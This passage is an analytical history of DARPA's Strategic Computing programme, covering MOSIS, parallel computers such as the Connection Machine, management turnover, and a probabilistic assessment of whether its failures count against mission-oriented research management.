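The number of MOSIS projects rose from 258 in 1981 to 1,790 in 1985, fell during a budget squeeze and a slump in demand for chips, and reached 1,880 in 1989. Roland and Shiman count more than 12,000 projects in the 1980s. Researchers usually waited about two months for their chips, and the average wait fell only slightly, from 9.9 weeks for one common type of chip in 1984 to 8.1 weeks for a more advanced type in 1989. MOSIS could sometimes deliver in three weeks, but a quick run might leave part of the wafer empty and so cost everyone more.

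The 1983 plan listed MOSIS among the equipment and services that researchers would share, but it was already working, so Strategic Computing did not create it. The programme did pay for its growth, apparently supplying about half of the $89 million that DARPA had committed to the institute under one order by May 1987. Some of the best-known designs to pass through MOSIS also predate the programme, including James Clark's graphics chip at Stanford, which led to Silicon Graphics, and early versions of the simplified processors that Sun Microsystems later sold. MOSIS missed at least one of its own dates, introducing a service for 1.25-micron parts in 1988 instead of 1983.

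Some evidence suggests that companies would not have provided a service like MOSIS. A private firm, SYNMOS, tried and was out of business by 1984. Two years later Paul Losleben, who had managed MOSIS for DARPA, studied whether a company could take it over and concluded that the risk was too great. He had reason to want DARPA to keep paying, but the usage figures support his conclusion. Universities accounted for 89 per cent of MOSIS's use and ordinary commercial customers for 1.5 per cent.

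MOSIS is therefore good evidence that DARPA shortened the wait between an idea and a working chip. It is weaker evidence that mission-oriented management works, because it was a routine service with no final product or end date, and some DARPA officials doubted that the agency should be running it at all.

Strategic Computing also bought computers for researchers as planned, but it chose badly. By the end of 1985 it had ordered more than 100 of the planned Lisp machines, at discounts of 35 per cent or more. Early in 1986 researchers began asking instead for ordinary workstations, which could run the same programs at a third or a quarter of the price. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the purchases, said that DARPA had bought what researchers asked for. That is a fair defence, but it means that neither he nor the researchers had foreseen the change.

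### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis proposed the Connection Machine in 1981, as a graduate student at MIT. In a conventional computer, a single processor fetches data from a separate memory, works on it and sends it back, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. Hillis wanted a huge number of simple processors, each with a little memory of its own, that could pass messages to one another. He hoped to use the machine for AI, with each processor storing one fact or concept and exchanging messages with processors that stored related ones.

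DARPA was supporting Hillis before Strategic Computing began, but the $250,000 he received in 1983 was too little to build a full prototype. He helped found Thinking Machines that June, and the new programme then paid for the computer. By 1986 the company had a machine with 65,536 processors.

The 1983 plan, which did not depend on the Connection Machine's design, called for prototypes of general-purpose parallel computers by mid-1986 and for machines with 1,000 processors. The Connection Machine more or less met the first goal and far exceeded the second, but its processors were very weak, each handling a single bit at a time. Using thousands of such processors was not new, since the British company ICL was already selling a computer with 4,096. Strategic Computing was probably the main reason anyone built the Connection Machine at that size and by that date, but similar computers existed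 without the programme.

The design suited some tasks very well. A picture of 256 by 256 points has 65,536 points, so each could have its own processor. The processors could smooth the picture by all averaging their points with the neighbouring ones at the same time, while a conventional computer would have to process the points one by one.

Other tasks were harder to program, because all the processors received the same instruction at once. If a program had to treat bright points one way and dark points another, the processors with dark points sat idle while the others worked, and then the reverse. Messages took longer to reach distant processors than neighbours, so a program's speed depended on where the programmer put the data. As with the expert systems, any work that could not be divided also limited the gain. If such work made up 1 per cent of a program, the program could run at most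 a hundred times faster.

Hillis had hoped that the Connection Machine would divide up problems by itself, but programmers often had to rethink a problem from scratch. Software written for conventional computers was little help. The effort was worthwhile mainly for large scientific calculations, such as simulations of flowing air or water, which apply the same operation to many points. In 1987 Thinking Machines added chips for fast arithmetic, and its customers came increasingly from science instead of AI.

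### Touchstone and the end of Thinking Machines

Intel's Touchstone project, which DARPA helped to fund, used far fewer but much more powerful processors. Its main prototype, the Delta, began running at Caltech in 1991 with about 500 processors arranged in a grid. Each could follow its own instructions, so none had to wait while others did a different job. Programmers still had to divide up the data and write commands to send results between processors, and a mistake could leave two processors waiting for each other indefinitely.

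The Delta ran at 13.9 billion calculations a second on a standard test, making it one of the fastest computers in the world. It showed that a company could build a leading supercomputer largely out of microprocessors, without the expensive custom circuits that Cray used. The 1983 plan did not mention Touchstone, which began in the late 1980s, when DARPA was turning from machine intelligence to high-performance computing. Strategic Computing had supported earlier work at Caltech on linking microprocessors, but Intel also invested heavily, so the programme was an important cause of the Delta but not clearly the main one.

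Thinking Machines moved in the same direction with its CM-5 of 1991, which replaced the tiny processors with ordinary ones from Sun's line. That line was based on designs researchers had tested through MOSIS. In June 1993 a CM-5 with 1,024 processors led the first published ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, at about 60 billion calculations a second.

That was about 6 per cent of the plan's goal for signal processors, a trillion operations a second. The plan's charts put this goal at about 1990, while Roland and Shiman give 1992. An Intel machine built for the Department of Energy passed a trillion calculations a second in December 1996, four to six years after those dates.

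Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. It had depended heavily on DARPA, which paid to develop parallel computers and, from 1989, also bought them for its researchers. Those purchases helped the company survive without finding enough other customers. DARPA's support was only part of the reason it failed. The end of the Cold War had reduced military demand, and cheap workstations were taking over many jobs that had once needed a supercomputer. Kendall Square Research, a rival, stopped making computers also in 1994, and Cray Computer Corporation went bankrupt in 1995.

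Branwen counts parallel computing as one of Strategic Computing's big successes even though Thinking Machines failed. He argues the programme proved that people could build, program and sell computers with thousands of processors, and that many later designs came from groups DARPA was funding in the 1980s. His case is strong for scientific supercomputers but weaker for the graphics processors that now do much of the computing for AI. These processors also apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, but companies developed them mainly for computer games.

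## Was the cause immature science or poor management?

Robert Cooper, Robert Kahn and Lynn Conway, who had planned Strategic Computing, all left DARPA in 1985, and deep budget cuts followed within months. The programme's failures may therefore be poor evidence about the method it was supposed to follow. But general-purpose vision and expert systems might have failed under any manager, because nobody knew how to build them.

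### The case against the managers

No one was clearly in charge of the programme in the first half of 1984. Kahn kept the programme in his head, and a colleague said he "gives you the brush and the fence and paints one board". Conway wanted an explicit process for coordinating the contractors. Her title, Assistant Director for Strategic Computing, left it unclear whether she worked for Kahn or for Cooper. Cooper called the arrangement "creative tension" and let it continue until July.

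He then created the Engineering Applications Office in November 1984 under Clinton Kelly, who took charge of the vehicle, while Kahn's office, IPTO, kept most of the technology base. Their work soon overlapped, because Kelly's office funded its own vision and route-planning software and IPTO funded its own vehicle, NavLab.

Conway left DARPA in March 1985, Cooper in July and Kahn in September. Strategic Computing had disappeared from the agency's organisation as a separate programme by February 1985, and it did not reappear until June 1986. Its parts still depended on one another. DARPA's planners wanted to run Battle Management simulations on the Butterfly, a parallel computer that the agency would not evaluate until mid-1986. Roland and Shiman found that nobody at DARPA had the job of deciding what to do if such a component came late.

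Saul Amarel, an AI researcher from Rutgers University, took over IPTO that September and merged the two offices the following spring. He had accepted the job on a promise of $192 million for IPTO but never received all of it. James Tegnalia, then DARPA's acting director, cared more about weapons than computers and held back some of the money. Robert Duncan, who became director in January 1986, favoured an aerospace plane that took $100 million of DARPA's budget in 1987.

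Congress also cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million, and in December 1985 the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act imposed cuts across the government. President Reagan exempted military personnel and his missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other defence work had to absorb their share of the cuts. The two computing offices bore 62 per cent of the combined cuts to DARPA's technical offices.

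| Fiscal year | Planned, $ million | Received, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | 49.1 |
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | About 150 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | About 150 | 132 |

The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. Over the five years the programme received about 77 per cent of the planned amount. Some of the 1985 shortfall was only a transfer, because DARPA had moved its gallium arsenide work and the money for it to the Strategic Defense Initiative.

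Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. DARPA's default was to back risky work, and Kahn, Cooper and Conway each had a different idea of how to improve on it. Ronald Ohlander, the manager for AI, wanted one contractor in each field to assemble the other contractors' components. Amarel preferred to have all the contractors work directly on one system, and he regrouped the projects. His successor, Jack Schwartz, backed whichever projects were advancing, and Stephen Squires increased a project's funding in stages as it produced results.

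These changes affected the research. Under Ohlander's scheme, Carnegie Mellon was supposed to combine other groups' vision software into a single system, but Amarel encouraged it to concentrate on NavLab. Robert Simpson, who managed vision after Ohlander left, had the power over funding that admirers of DARPA's method value. He considered making cooperation a condition of the contractors' funding but decided against it.

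On this reading, DARPA never properly tried mission-oriented management in Strategic Computing. The programme had goals and dates, but no single person had the authority, money and time to enforce them across its parts.

Much of the disruption was normal for DARPA, which weakens this defence. Managers there usually leave after a few years, and Cooper's four years made him the agency's longest-serving director up to the time Roland and Shiman wrote. A ten-year plan with interlocking dates needed more continuity than DARPA was set up to provide. Better managers would still have had to hand over to successors, though they might have done it well.

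### The case that the science was not ready

Some experts had doubted the science before any of this happened. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the Mitre Corporation, worked on the Defense Science Board's 1984 study of the programme. Neither thought AI was as mature as the plan suggested. Brooks feared that young scientists would waste their efforts on "unripe real problems or over-abstracted toy ones". Their warning is better evidence than a judgement made after the failure, but they were warning about AI in general and did not predict that speech would do better than vision.

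DARPA's planners had reason to be optimistic about vision. Earlier researchers had mostly invented a separate method for each job, such as guiding a missile by comparing the terrain with a stored map. In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr offered a more general theory of how a program could build a sketch of a scene from cues such as shading, texture and edges. Many researchers hoped that faster computers would let them turn this theory into standard methods for recognising what was in a camera image.

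The faster computers arrived, but the standard methods were still missing. Roland and Shiman report that vision benefited less from extra computing power than any other part of AI in the programme. A plan drafted in 1987 dropped the goal of reconnaissance in a changing scene. In the early 1990s, researchers were less optimistic about general vision than they had been ten years before.

The budget cuts do not explain this well. If progress had been proportional to funding, five years' work would have taken about six and a half years on 77 per cent of the planned funds. This estimate is rough because sudden cuts also prevent new projects from starting, but it suggests a delay rather than the abandonment of a goal.

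AI research also lost less than other work. Its budget for fiscal 1986 fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million the next year. The managers spread the cut evenly across the AI fields. Over the same two years, the budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to $20.7 million, although the Strategic Defense Initiative added $15.2 million in 1987. Parallel computers still advanced much faster than vision.

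The cuts to computing could still have hurt AI indirectly. Roland and Shiman say that the teams working on the vehicle and Battle Management did not get all the parallel machines they expected. A vision group can test fewer approaches without a fast computer.

### Schwartz and the change of goal

Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the merged office in autumn 1987. (Roland and Shiman's book gives both September and November.) He had just published an encyclopedia article, "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence", arguing that the field had yet to find "any unifying principles of self organization". He thought expert systems had succeeded through clever programming for particular jobs. If he was right, no one could yet build a general-purpose expert system, because the principles it required were still unknown.

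Schwartz compared DARPA to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it, whatever the current. He wanted it to wait for a wave, like a surfer. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers, and he concluded that DARPA's budget was too small to push a whole technology forward. He also thought that money could not replace a missing idea, and he compared pursuing AI with the existing methods to trying to row to the moon, which no number of rowers could do.

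He cut DARPA's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. On one early trip he gave each research leader 15 minutes or less to justify the group's funding. After a presentation at Carnegie Mellon on three years of measured progress, he told the researchers that he "didn't see any new ideas".

But Schwartz cut only some AI work. He gave more money to speech, where researchers were developing standard tests, and to NavLab, and he started new work on neural networks and machine learning. His largest commitment was to parallel computing. He had worked on a parallel computer in New York and first came into contact with DARPA when he applied for Strategic Computing money to develop it. He was therefore not neutral between AI and computer design, though that doesn't make his judgement wrong.

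A month after Schwartz arrived, Squires gave the new policy a goal by proposing a five-year programme to build computers that could perform a trillion operations a second. It kept Strategic Computing's layers of chips, computers and applications but left out machine intelligence. The applications were now mostly scientific and engineering calculations, such as those used in aircraft design.

This fitted a larger federal effort in high-performance computing. The White House science office published a plan for that effort in 1989, centred on "grand challenges" such as predicting the climate and designing drugs, and Congress passed a law to support it in 1991. DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, though the programme did not formally end until 30 June 1993. Squires had drafted a plan for a second phase in 1989, with machine intelligence reduced to a part of "software",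 but DARPA never released it.

Schwartz's policy probably kept DARPA from wasting money on general expert systems. But an agency that funds only work that is advancing may neglect the problems holding everything else back. In May 1993 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, criticised DARPA for "overemphasizing hardware" while the software for highly parallel computers was still too primitive to make them useful.

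### Comparing the parts of the programme

Some parts of the programme did well under the same agency, in the same decade and through the same budget crisis as the parts that failed. This is evidence against bad management as the main cause of failure, since it should have held back most of the programme. Two of DARPA's managers, Allen Sears and Robert Simpson, each ran one field that advanced and one that did not. Simpson's successful field was natural language, meaning programs that process written English.

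| Field | Manager from the mid-1980s | Contractors assembling the system | Progress by 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Sears | Carnegie Mellon; Texas Instruments for the cockpit | Vocabulary up from 250 words to 1,000 since January 1986, with 95% accuracy |
| General expert systems | Sears | Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, working separately | Prototype software; goal reduced from 30,000 rules to 10,000 or more |
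| Natural language | Simpson | BBN, New York University and partners | Working system in the Navy's test bed |
| Vision | Simpson | Carnegie Mellon | NavLab driving slowly in a park; most ambitious goals dropped |

It would be hard to blame the failures on either man, or on Carnegie Mellon, which was responsible for assembling both a speech system and a vision system. But four fields is a small sample. If two of them succeed, four of the six possible pairs give each manager one success, so chance alone would produce this pattern two times out of three, even if managers mattered a good deal.

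Continuity of management does not explain the results either. Al Brandenstein, Squires and Kelly all helped plan the programme in 1983 and stayed on after its founders left. Brandenstein's naval planning system and Squires's parallel computers did well, but Kelly's vehicle did not. The speech work changed managers twice, from Ohlander to Sears and then to Charles Wayne, and kept improving.

The state of the methods fits the results better than poor management does. Speech systems improved with more recordings and faster computers, and the Navy's planners had a limited set of tasks and could wait for answers. Nobody had a comparable way to make vision programs work in all surroundings or expert systems work on all subjects.

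DARPA had not neglected the fields that failed. Roland and Shiman describe expert systems and vision as the two most promising technologies at the start, whereas the agency had abandoned speech only a few years earlier. Vision is therefore unlikely to have failed because managers cared less about it. DARPA also could not simply have picked out which of the four fields were ready in 1983.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the same disruption can harm one project more than another. A year without a leader does little harm to a project that can run on the computers it already has, but it may be disastrous for one that is waiting for several other teams. The vehicle needed new chips, computers and vision programs to arrive together, while the Navy's first expert system was useful without most of them. Poor coordination could therefore have hurt the vehicle far more than the expert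 system, even with the same managers in charge of both.

The Navy also worked closely with Brandenstein's contractors, while the Army showed little interest in the vehicle. Finding a willing user is part of a manager's job, so good management, as well as an easier problem, may have helped the naval system succeed.

The early goals for speech were modest, whereas Kelly had deliberately set ambitious ones for the vehicle. With lower targets, the same vision programs would have been judged more favourably. But vision research had produced no general method, so its poor record is not due only to Kelly's targets.

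Speech researchers also had common tests, whereas in 1990 DARPA's vision manager was still trying to establish a standard framework into which different groups' components would fit. Better management might have provided one sooner, but the delay was partly due to the difficulty of scoring vision systems. Researchers have to agree on what a correct description of a scene would contain before they can count its errors as easily as the wrong words in a transcript.

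The choice of contractors is stronger evidence of poor management in expert systems than in vision. DARPA hired two start-ups to develop the general-purpose expert-system tools, and Sears seldom visited their laboratories. DARPA gave the vision work to some of the strongest university groups in the country, and it still fell short.

The comparison is less useful after 1987, because Schwartz was moving money towards whatever was already doing well. A field that advanced in 1990 may have done so because it had more funding. But by 1987 speech was already improving quickly, while the goals for vision and expert systems were shrinking, so immature science better explains the failures in those two fields. Poor management better explains the duplicated work and the difficulty of getting the parts to fit together, and it probably made the vehicle worse than it had to be.

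### Evidence that could separate the causes

A well-run programme on an equally immature problem would be a better test. Specialists with no stake in the funding would have to judge the problem's maturity before the work began, since otherwise people could blame any failure on immature science. The programme would also need a steady budget and the same leader for most of its life. Its failure would support the scientific explanation, while its success would strengthen the case that Strategic Computing was poorly managed.

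Japan's Fifth Generation project offers a partial comparison because it pursued similar goals in the same decade under different managers. According to Branwen's *ARPA and SCI*, most Western assessments call it a failure or at least unproductive. That fits the explanation that the science was immature, but it would be strong evidence only if the Japanese project had been well run. What Strategic Computing would have achieved if DARPA had kept closer to its original structure and aims is "unanswerable", according to Alic's review for *Issues in Science and Technology*.

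DARPA's files could help answer the question. A memo written when a project first fell behind might show whether the researchers lacked money, equipment or a workable idea. Roland and Shiman had better access to such records than an outsider would, but they never got all the files they asked for, and DARPA staff usually laughed at their requests for e-mail. Roland and Shiman found more and better documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements than they got from the agency.

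DARPA had commissioned the history, and Squires wanted the two historians to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues, but they insisted on other evidence. The agency's agents and Duke University, where both men worked, then spent months arguing over who would control the findings. A later office director, Howard Frank, withdrew DARPA's support because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against the agency.

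These conditions could have biased the history in either direction. Most interviewees wanted to discuss technology and would not criticise their colleagues on the record, so the book may miss some bad management. But Roland and Shiman organised much of their story around individual managers, which may make management look more important than it was. Some evidence that might have settled the question is probably gone. When DARPA moved offices in the early 1990s, its computing staff ignored repeated reminders to pack their files, and most of a roomful of records was lost.

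## How far two programmes count against mission-oriented management

Missing files make it hard to say why particular projects fell behind, but most of the dates are clear. The table compares the main promises of both programmes with two later events: the first time anybody, inside or outside DARPA's programmes, had a comparable capability, and the start of routine use.

| Promise | Target | First comparable capability | Routine use | Delay to capability | Delay to routine use |
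|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected speech, 1,000 words, artificial grammar | 1976 | 1976, Harpy | 1997, dictation | None | 21 years |
| Office speech, 10,000 words, natural grammar | 1992 | 1993, according to Roland and Shiman | 1997, dictation | 1 year | 5 years |
| Vehicle on roads, 80 km/h | 1990 | 1987, on an empty German motorway | About 2020, driverless taxis | 3 years early | About 30 years |
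| Vehicle across country, 10 km/h | 1989 | 2005, desert race | No clear date | 16 years | Unknown |
| Pilot's Associate, full mission in real time | September 1990 | June 1992 | None by 2000 | Nearly 2 years | More than 9 years |
| Expert systems, 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second | 1993 | Never, in the military applications | Never | No end date | No end date |
| Computer, a trillion operations a second | 1990 or 1992 | December 1996 | 1997, in a government laboratory | 4 to 6 years | 5 to 7 years |
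| Navy planning system | None given | 1986 | 1987 | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |

Some of these matches are generous. The German van drove on a motorway with no other traffic, the desert racers followed a corridor DARPA had set, and the dictation programs of 1997 had to adapt to each user's voice. Routine use is also a matter of degree. According to the review in Issues in Science and Technology, 90 per cent of Thinking Machines' parallel computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors, so the machines were in regular use but had few other buyers.

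DARPA never promised dictation software for 1976 or driverless taxis for 1990, so the last column shows how long people waited rather than how late DARPA was. Most delays to a first capability were six years or less. The longest waits came afterwards, while engineers turned machines that could do the job once into products people would buy.

### Lateness and research lag

How late a project is depends on the plan it is measured against. Roland and Shiman record that Intel and Sandia National Laboratories achieved a trillion-operation computer late in 1996 by linking 7,264 Pentium processors. That was four to six years late by the 1983 plan, but it met the 1996 target that Stephen Squires was aiming for by 1991. Neither plan helps to establish when such a computer would have appeared without DARPA's involvement.

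In symbols, a programme's effect on research lag is

T₀ − T₁,

where T₁ is the year when routine use began and T₀ is the year when it would have begun without the programme. Historians can usually find T₁, but they have to estimate T₀. For that they need to know what people outside the programme were doing at the time, how much those people learned from it, and what its researchers would have worked on otherwise.

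A programme can speed up research without shortening the lag, because a product often depends on several things. Dictation software needed both good methods and cheap, fast computers, so it had to wait for whichever came later. Suppose that suitable computers became affordable in 1997, and that the methods were ready in 1992 with DARPA's help but would have been ready in 1996 without it. (The dates for the methods are invented.) The software arrives in 1997 either way, so having the methods four years sooner makes no difference to users. If the methods would have taken until 2001 without DARPA, its help shortens the lag by four years.

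Dragon Systems had to simplify its speech recognition methods to suit the desktop computers of the day, so DARPA may have advanced the science by several years without bringing the product forward much.

### Other programmes as comparisons

IBM's dictation program appeared within months of Dragon's. Taken at face value, this means that T₀ − T₁ was less than a year for the speech programme.

That estimate is probably too low, because IBM had learned from DARPA's contractors. If their work saved IBM two years (an invented figure), IBM's program would otherwise have appeared in about 1999, and DARPA's effect would be nearer two years. Any comparison with an outside group understates a programme's effect if the programme helped that group. The size of the error is unknown here, but it would have to be large for the first speech programme to have been a major reason that dictation software arrived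 sooner.

For vehicles, the best comparison is Ernst Dickmanns's work at the Bundeswehr University Munich. His program kept a running model of the van's motion and the shape of the road, used it to predict where the edges of the road would appear in the next picture, and examined only small windows around those places. This took far less computing than processing the whole picture, as Martin Marietta's software had to, so the program could correct the steering many times a second. In 1987 his van reached 96 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway, while Martin Marietta's vehicle had a top speed of about 20 km/h. In 1995 a later car drove from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic with little human help.

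Fast driving on a good road would therefore have come without DARPA, and DARPA's 1990 target for road speed was not absurd. Driving across open country was a much harder problem, and Dickmanns's method depended on a road of predictable shape. The German lead did not produce a driverless taxi. The comparison is also a poor test of management, because from 1987 much of the German work belonged to PROMETHEUS, a large European programme that was run with the carmakers and had its own demonstrations.

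Besides Japan's Fifth Generation project, Britain's Alvey programme offers a comparison for machine intelligence. It began in 1983 as an answer to the Japanese project and paid groups of companies and universities to work on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and the ways people use computers. Neither DARPA nor the British and Japanese programmes produced a general-purpose expert system, so there is no sign that DARPA's method had an advantage on this kind of problem. However, all three programmes relied heavily on software that reasoned with explicit rules or logic, so they could easily have failed for the same reason, and counting them as three separate tests would exaggerate the evidence.

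Roland and Shiman report that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during Strategic Computing. They divide the credit among several other research programmes, the chip and computer makers, Microsoft, and the entertainment industry, which paid for advances in computer graphics. Some of Strategic Computing's supporters thought Japan had chosen the wrong approach before the American programme began. If they were right, the lead would have grown without the programme.

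The programmes could also have lengthened the lag. DARPA paid for most American research in AI, so by favouring hand-written rules it may have drawn people away from methods that learn from data. Strategic Computing's plan left out neural networks, but Dean Pomerleau developed one in a group the programme supported. This is too little evidence to show that either programme held the field back.

### What two cases can prove

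Suppose the outcomes of programmes run in DARPA's way are independent. If 80 per cent succeed, enough to call the method reliable, the probability that two programmes both fail is 0.2², or 0.04. If only 15 per cent succeed, as Roland and Shiman's suggested failure rate implies, the probability is 0.85², or about 0.72. Two failures are about 18 times as likely at the lower rate, so someone who had thought the two rates equally plausible should now be about 95 per cent sure of the lower one.

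Counting the speech programme as a success removes nearly all of this evidence. The probability of one success and one failure, in either order, is

- 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if the success rate is 80 per cent
- 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.26 if it is 15 per cent.

The result now slightly favours the higher rate, and the same person would be 56 per cent sure that the method is reliable. A success rate of 50 per cent fits the two cases better than either of those rates, but the cases would be unsurprising under almost any rate.

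The choice of test therefore matters more than the arithmetic. If success means meeting a written specification on time, the speech programme succeeded and Strategic Computing failed. If it means giving the armed services something they used, the results are reversed, because the Navy kept its planning system and nobody fielded Harpy. Both programmes failed only when judged by their broad aims of computers that could follow ordinary speech and machines that could think. A critic who relies on 0.04 has to apply that test to all of DARPA's programmes, and few of the agency's defenders would claim that 80 per cent of them pass it.

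The outcomes were not independent either. The same office ran both programmes, and Carnegie Mellon was a leading contractor in each. In the extreme case, where the first failure guarantees the second, two failures provide no more evidence than one. The probabilities of both programmes failing become 0.2 and 0.85, and the evidence favours the lower success rate by about four to one instead of 18 to one.

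The two programmes also did not use quite the same method. Lawrence Roberts started the speech programme before most of the growth in procurement rules, and Robert Cooper started Strategic Computing after it. The Good Science Project suggests that this growth may have been DARPA's largest shift. Averaging the two results therefore does not give the success rate of either man's method.

### Cases chosen by their outcome

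All these calculations assume that whoever picked the two programmes did not know how they had turned out, but people who cite them as counter-examples do know. Two programmes chosen because they failed will be failures whether the success rate is 80 per cent or 15 per cent, so they provide no information about which rate is correct.

Selection is usually less extreme than this. Suppose that writers are five times as likely to discuss a failed programme as a successful one. With a true success rate of 80 per cent, failures would make up

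(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8) = 56 per cent

of the programmes people discuss, and the probability that two of them were both failures would be 0.31. With a success rate of 15 per cent it would be 0.93. The evidence for the lower rate falls from 18 to one to three to one.

Strategic Computing is known for more than its failure. Roland and Shiman found that most of its veterans believed it had made a historic contribution and wanted the history to reflect that. But people who cite it against mission-oriented management have usually chosen it for its disappointing result.

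Favourable accounts of DARPA are also selective. *DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991), a study prepared for the agency, covers "selected" projects. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's directors never mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's successes for Congress at budget time. A list of successes such as the ARPANET and stealth aircraft is as poor a guide to DARPA's success rate as two disappointing AI programmes.

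People can also select cases by deciding afterwards which programmes followed the method. *The DARPA Model*, a collection of writings on the agency, calls Project AGILE an "ignominious failure". AGILE provided technical support for counterinsurgency in Vietnam for about a decade, and the book says its features were contrary to almost everything the other chapters identify with DARPA. That may well be true, but anyone who leaves AGILE out for this reason must, to be consistent, also leave out successes that did not follow the method, including much of the computing research of the 1960s, which had no deadlines.

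The usual descriptions of the method make this kind of sorting easy. Russell (2023) calls the explanations of why such agencies succeed "insightful but paradoxical" and hard to put into practice. An agency is supposed to stay agile while building continuity, and to drop many ideas early without abandoning one that would have worked. Observers can blame almost any failure on too little agility or too little continuity, and credit a success to the right balance. They therefore have to decide which programmes count as evidence about the method before they know the results.

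### The 85 per cent failure rate

The 15 per cent used in these calculations is weakly supported. Roland and Shiman write in their conclusion that DARPA "may fail on 85 percent of its attempts", and a little later they qualify the same figure with "perhaps". They give no source for it there.

The *Los Angeles Times* published a similar figure in August 2003. According to *Mother Jones*, which drew on that article, DARPA's chief said that 85 to 90 per cent of projects failed to meet their full objectives. The article came out a year after Roland and Shiman's book, so it cannot be their source. Both figures could come from a number that people at DARPA used in conversation, since Roland and Shiman interviewed dozens of them, but this is a guess.

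DARPA had little reason to hide a high failure rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) lists tolerance of failure among the reasons people see the agency as a model. An official who quotes a high rate is partly advertising that DARPA takes risks.

The meaning of the 85 per cent failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. *Mother Jones* refers to "full objectives", while *DARPA's Bizarre Failures*, a blog post about the same newspaper article, refers to "stated goals". If a project has ten objectives and an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. About 89 per cent of such projects would fall short of their full objectives, even though they met four-fifths of them on average. An 85 per cent failure rate could therefore describe an agency whose projects mostly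 achieve little, or one whose projects usually meet most of their objectives but rarely all of them.

### Programmes followed from the start

A fairer test follows every programme that began in a given year to its end. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) did this for 18 programmes that DARPA began in fiscal 1991. By 2001, 12 of them (67 per cent) had passed a product to the armed services. With so few programmes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 87 per cent. A rate of 15 per cent is very unlikely, because the chance of 12 or more successes would then be about one in a million.

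This is consistent with the 85 per cent figure, which measures something different. A programme can deliver one useful product and still miss most of its objectives, as Strategic Computing did. By Richardson's test, the Navy's planning system alone would probably have made the whole of Strategic Computing a success.

The figure of 67 per cent may be too flattering. Five of the 18 programmes existed mainly to get a product into use, and four were consortia in which companies shared the cost and perhaps avoided the riskiest work. Without those nine, the rate falls to five out of nine, or 56 per cent. Richardson also counted a product as handed over if a major development programme had adopted it, even if no soldier was using it yet. The products from 1991 had less impact on average than DARPA's other products of the decade. DARPA paid for the study, and its programme manager contributed ideas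 and information.

However, looser ways of counting may miss many successes. Before the detailed search, Richardson's team compiled a list of DARPA's successes in the 1990s from documents and interviews. The list contained only half of the successes that the team later found among the 1991 programmes, so relying on it would have given a success rate of six out of 18, or 33 per cent. DARPA keeps poor records, its managers leave, and the companies that finish a product often do not mention who paid for the early work. A critic who searches from memory will therefore find too few successes, even without wanting to find failures.

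Richardson compares the 67 per cent with the 33 per cent projected in 1996 for DARPA's Technology Reinvestment Project, and with an expected 18 to 25 per cent based on Stevens and Burley's 1997 data on how often companies' development projects succeed. The comparison with industry is loose, because a company has to find paying customers, while DARPA has to persuade a military service to adopt its product. It is better evidence for Richardson's modest conclusion, that DARPA does at least a credible job, than for any claim that DARPA's management is three times as good as industry's.

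The study is also a limited guide to programmes as large as Strategic Computing. Ten of the 12 successes came from programmes costing less than $100 million, about a tenth of what Strategic Computing cost. Most of DARPA's programmes are small, so this doesn't prove that small programmes do better. But Richardson concludes that products meant to solve national problems are harder to develop and hand over than those made for a single customer. High turnover among managers makes the handover even harder.

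Other evidence of this kind was scarce for a long time. *ARPA and SCI* quotes Azoulay and colleagues, who in 2018 knew of only one quantitative analysis that used internal programme data from an agency of this type. That analysis was Goldstein and Kearney's work on ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA.

Richardson's study measures how often DARPA hands something over. To measure a programme's effect on research lag, the agency would also need to ask specialists with no stake in the programme, when it begins, to estimate when the same capability would arrive without it. The agency could later compare their estimates with what happened. Newer agencies influenced by DARPA, such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), could do this cheaply.

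Roland and Shiman want Congress to require a post-mortem whenever it pays for a project on the scale of Strategic Computing. That would help explain what went wrong, but it cannot recover a forecast that nobody wrote down when the project began.
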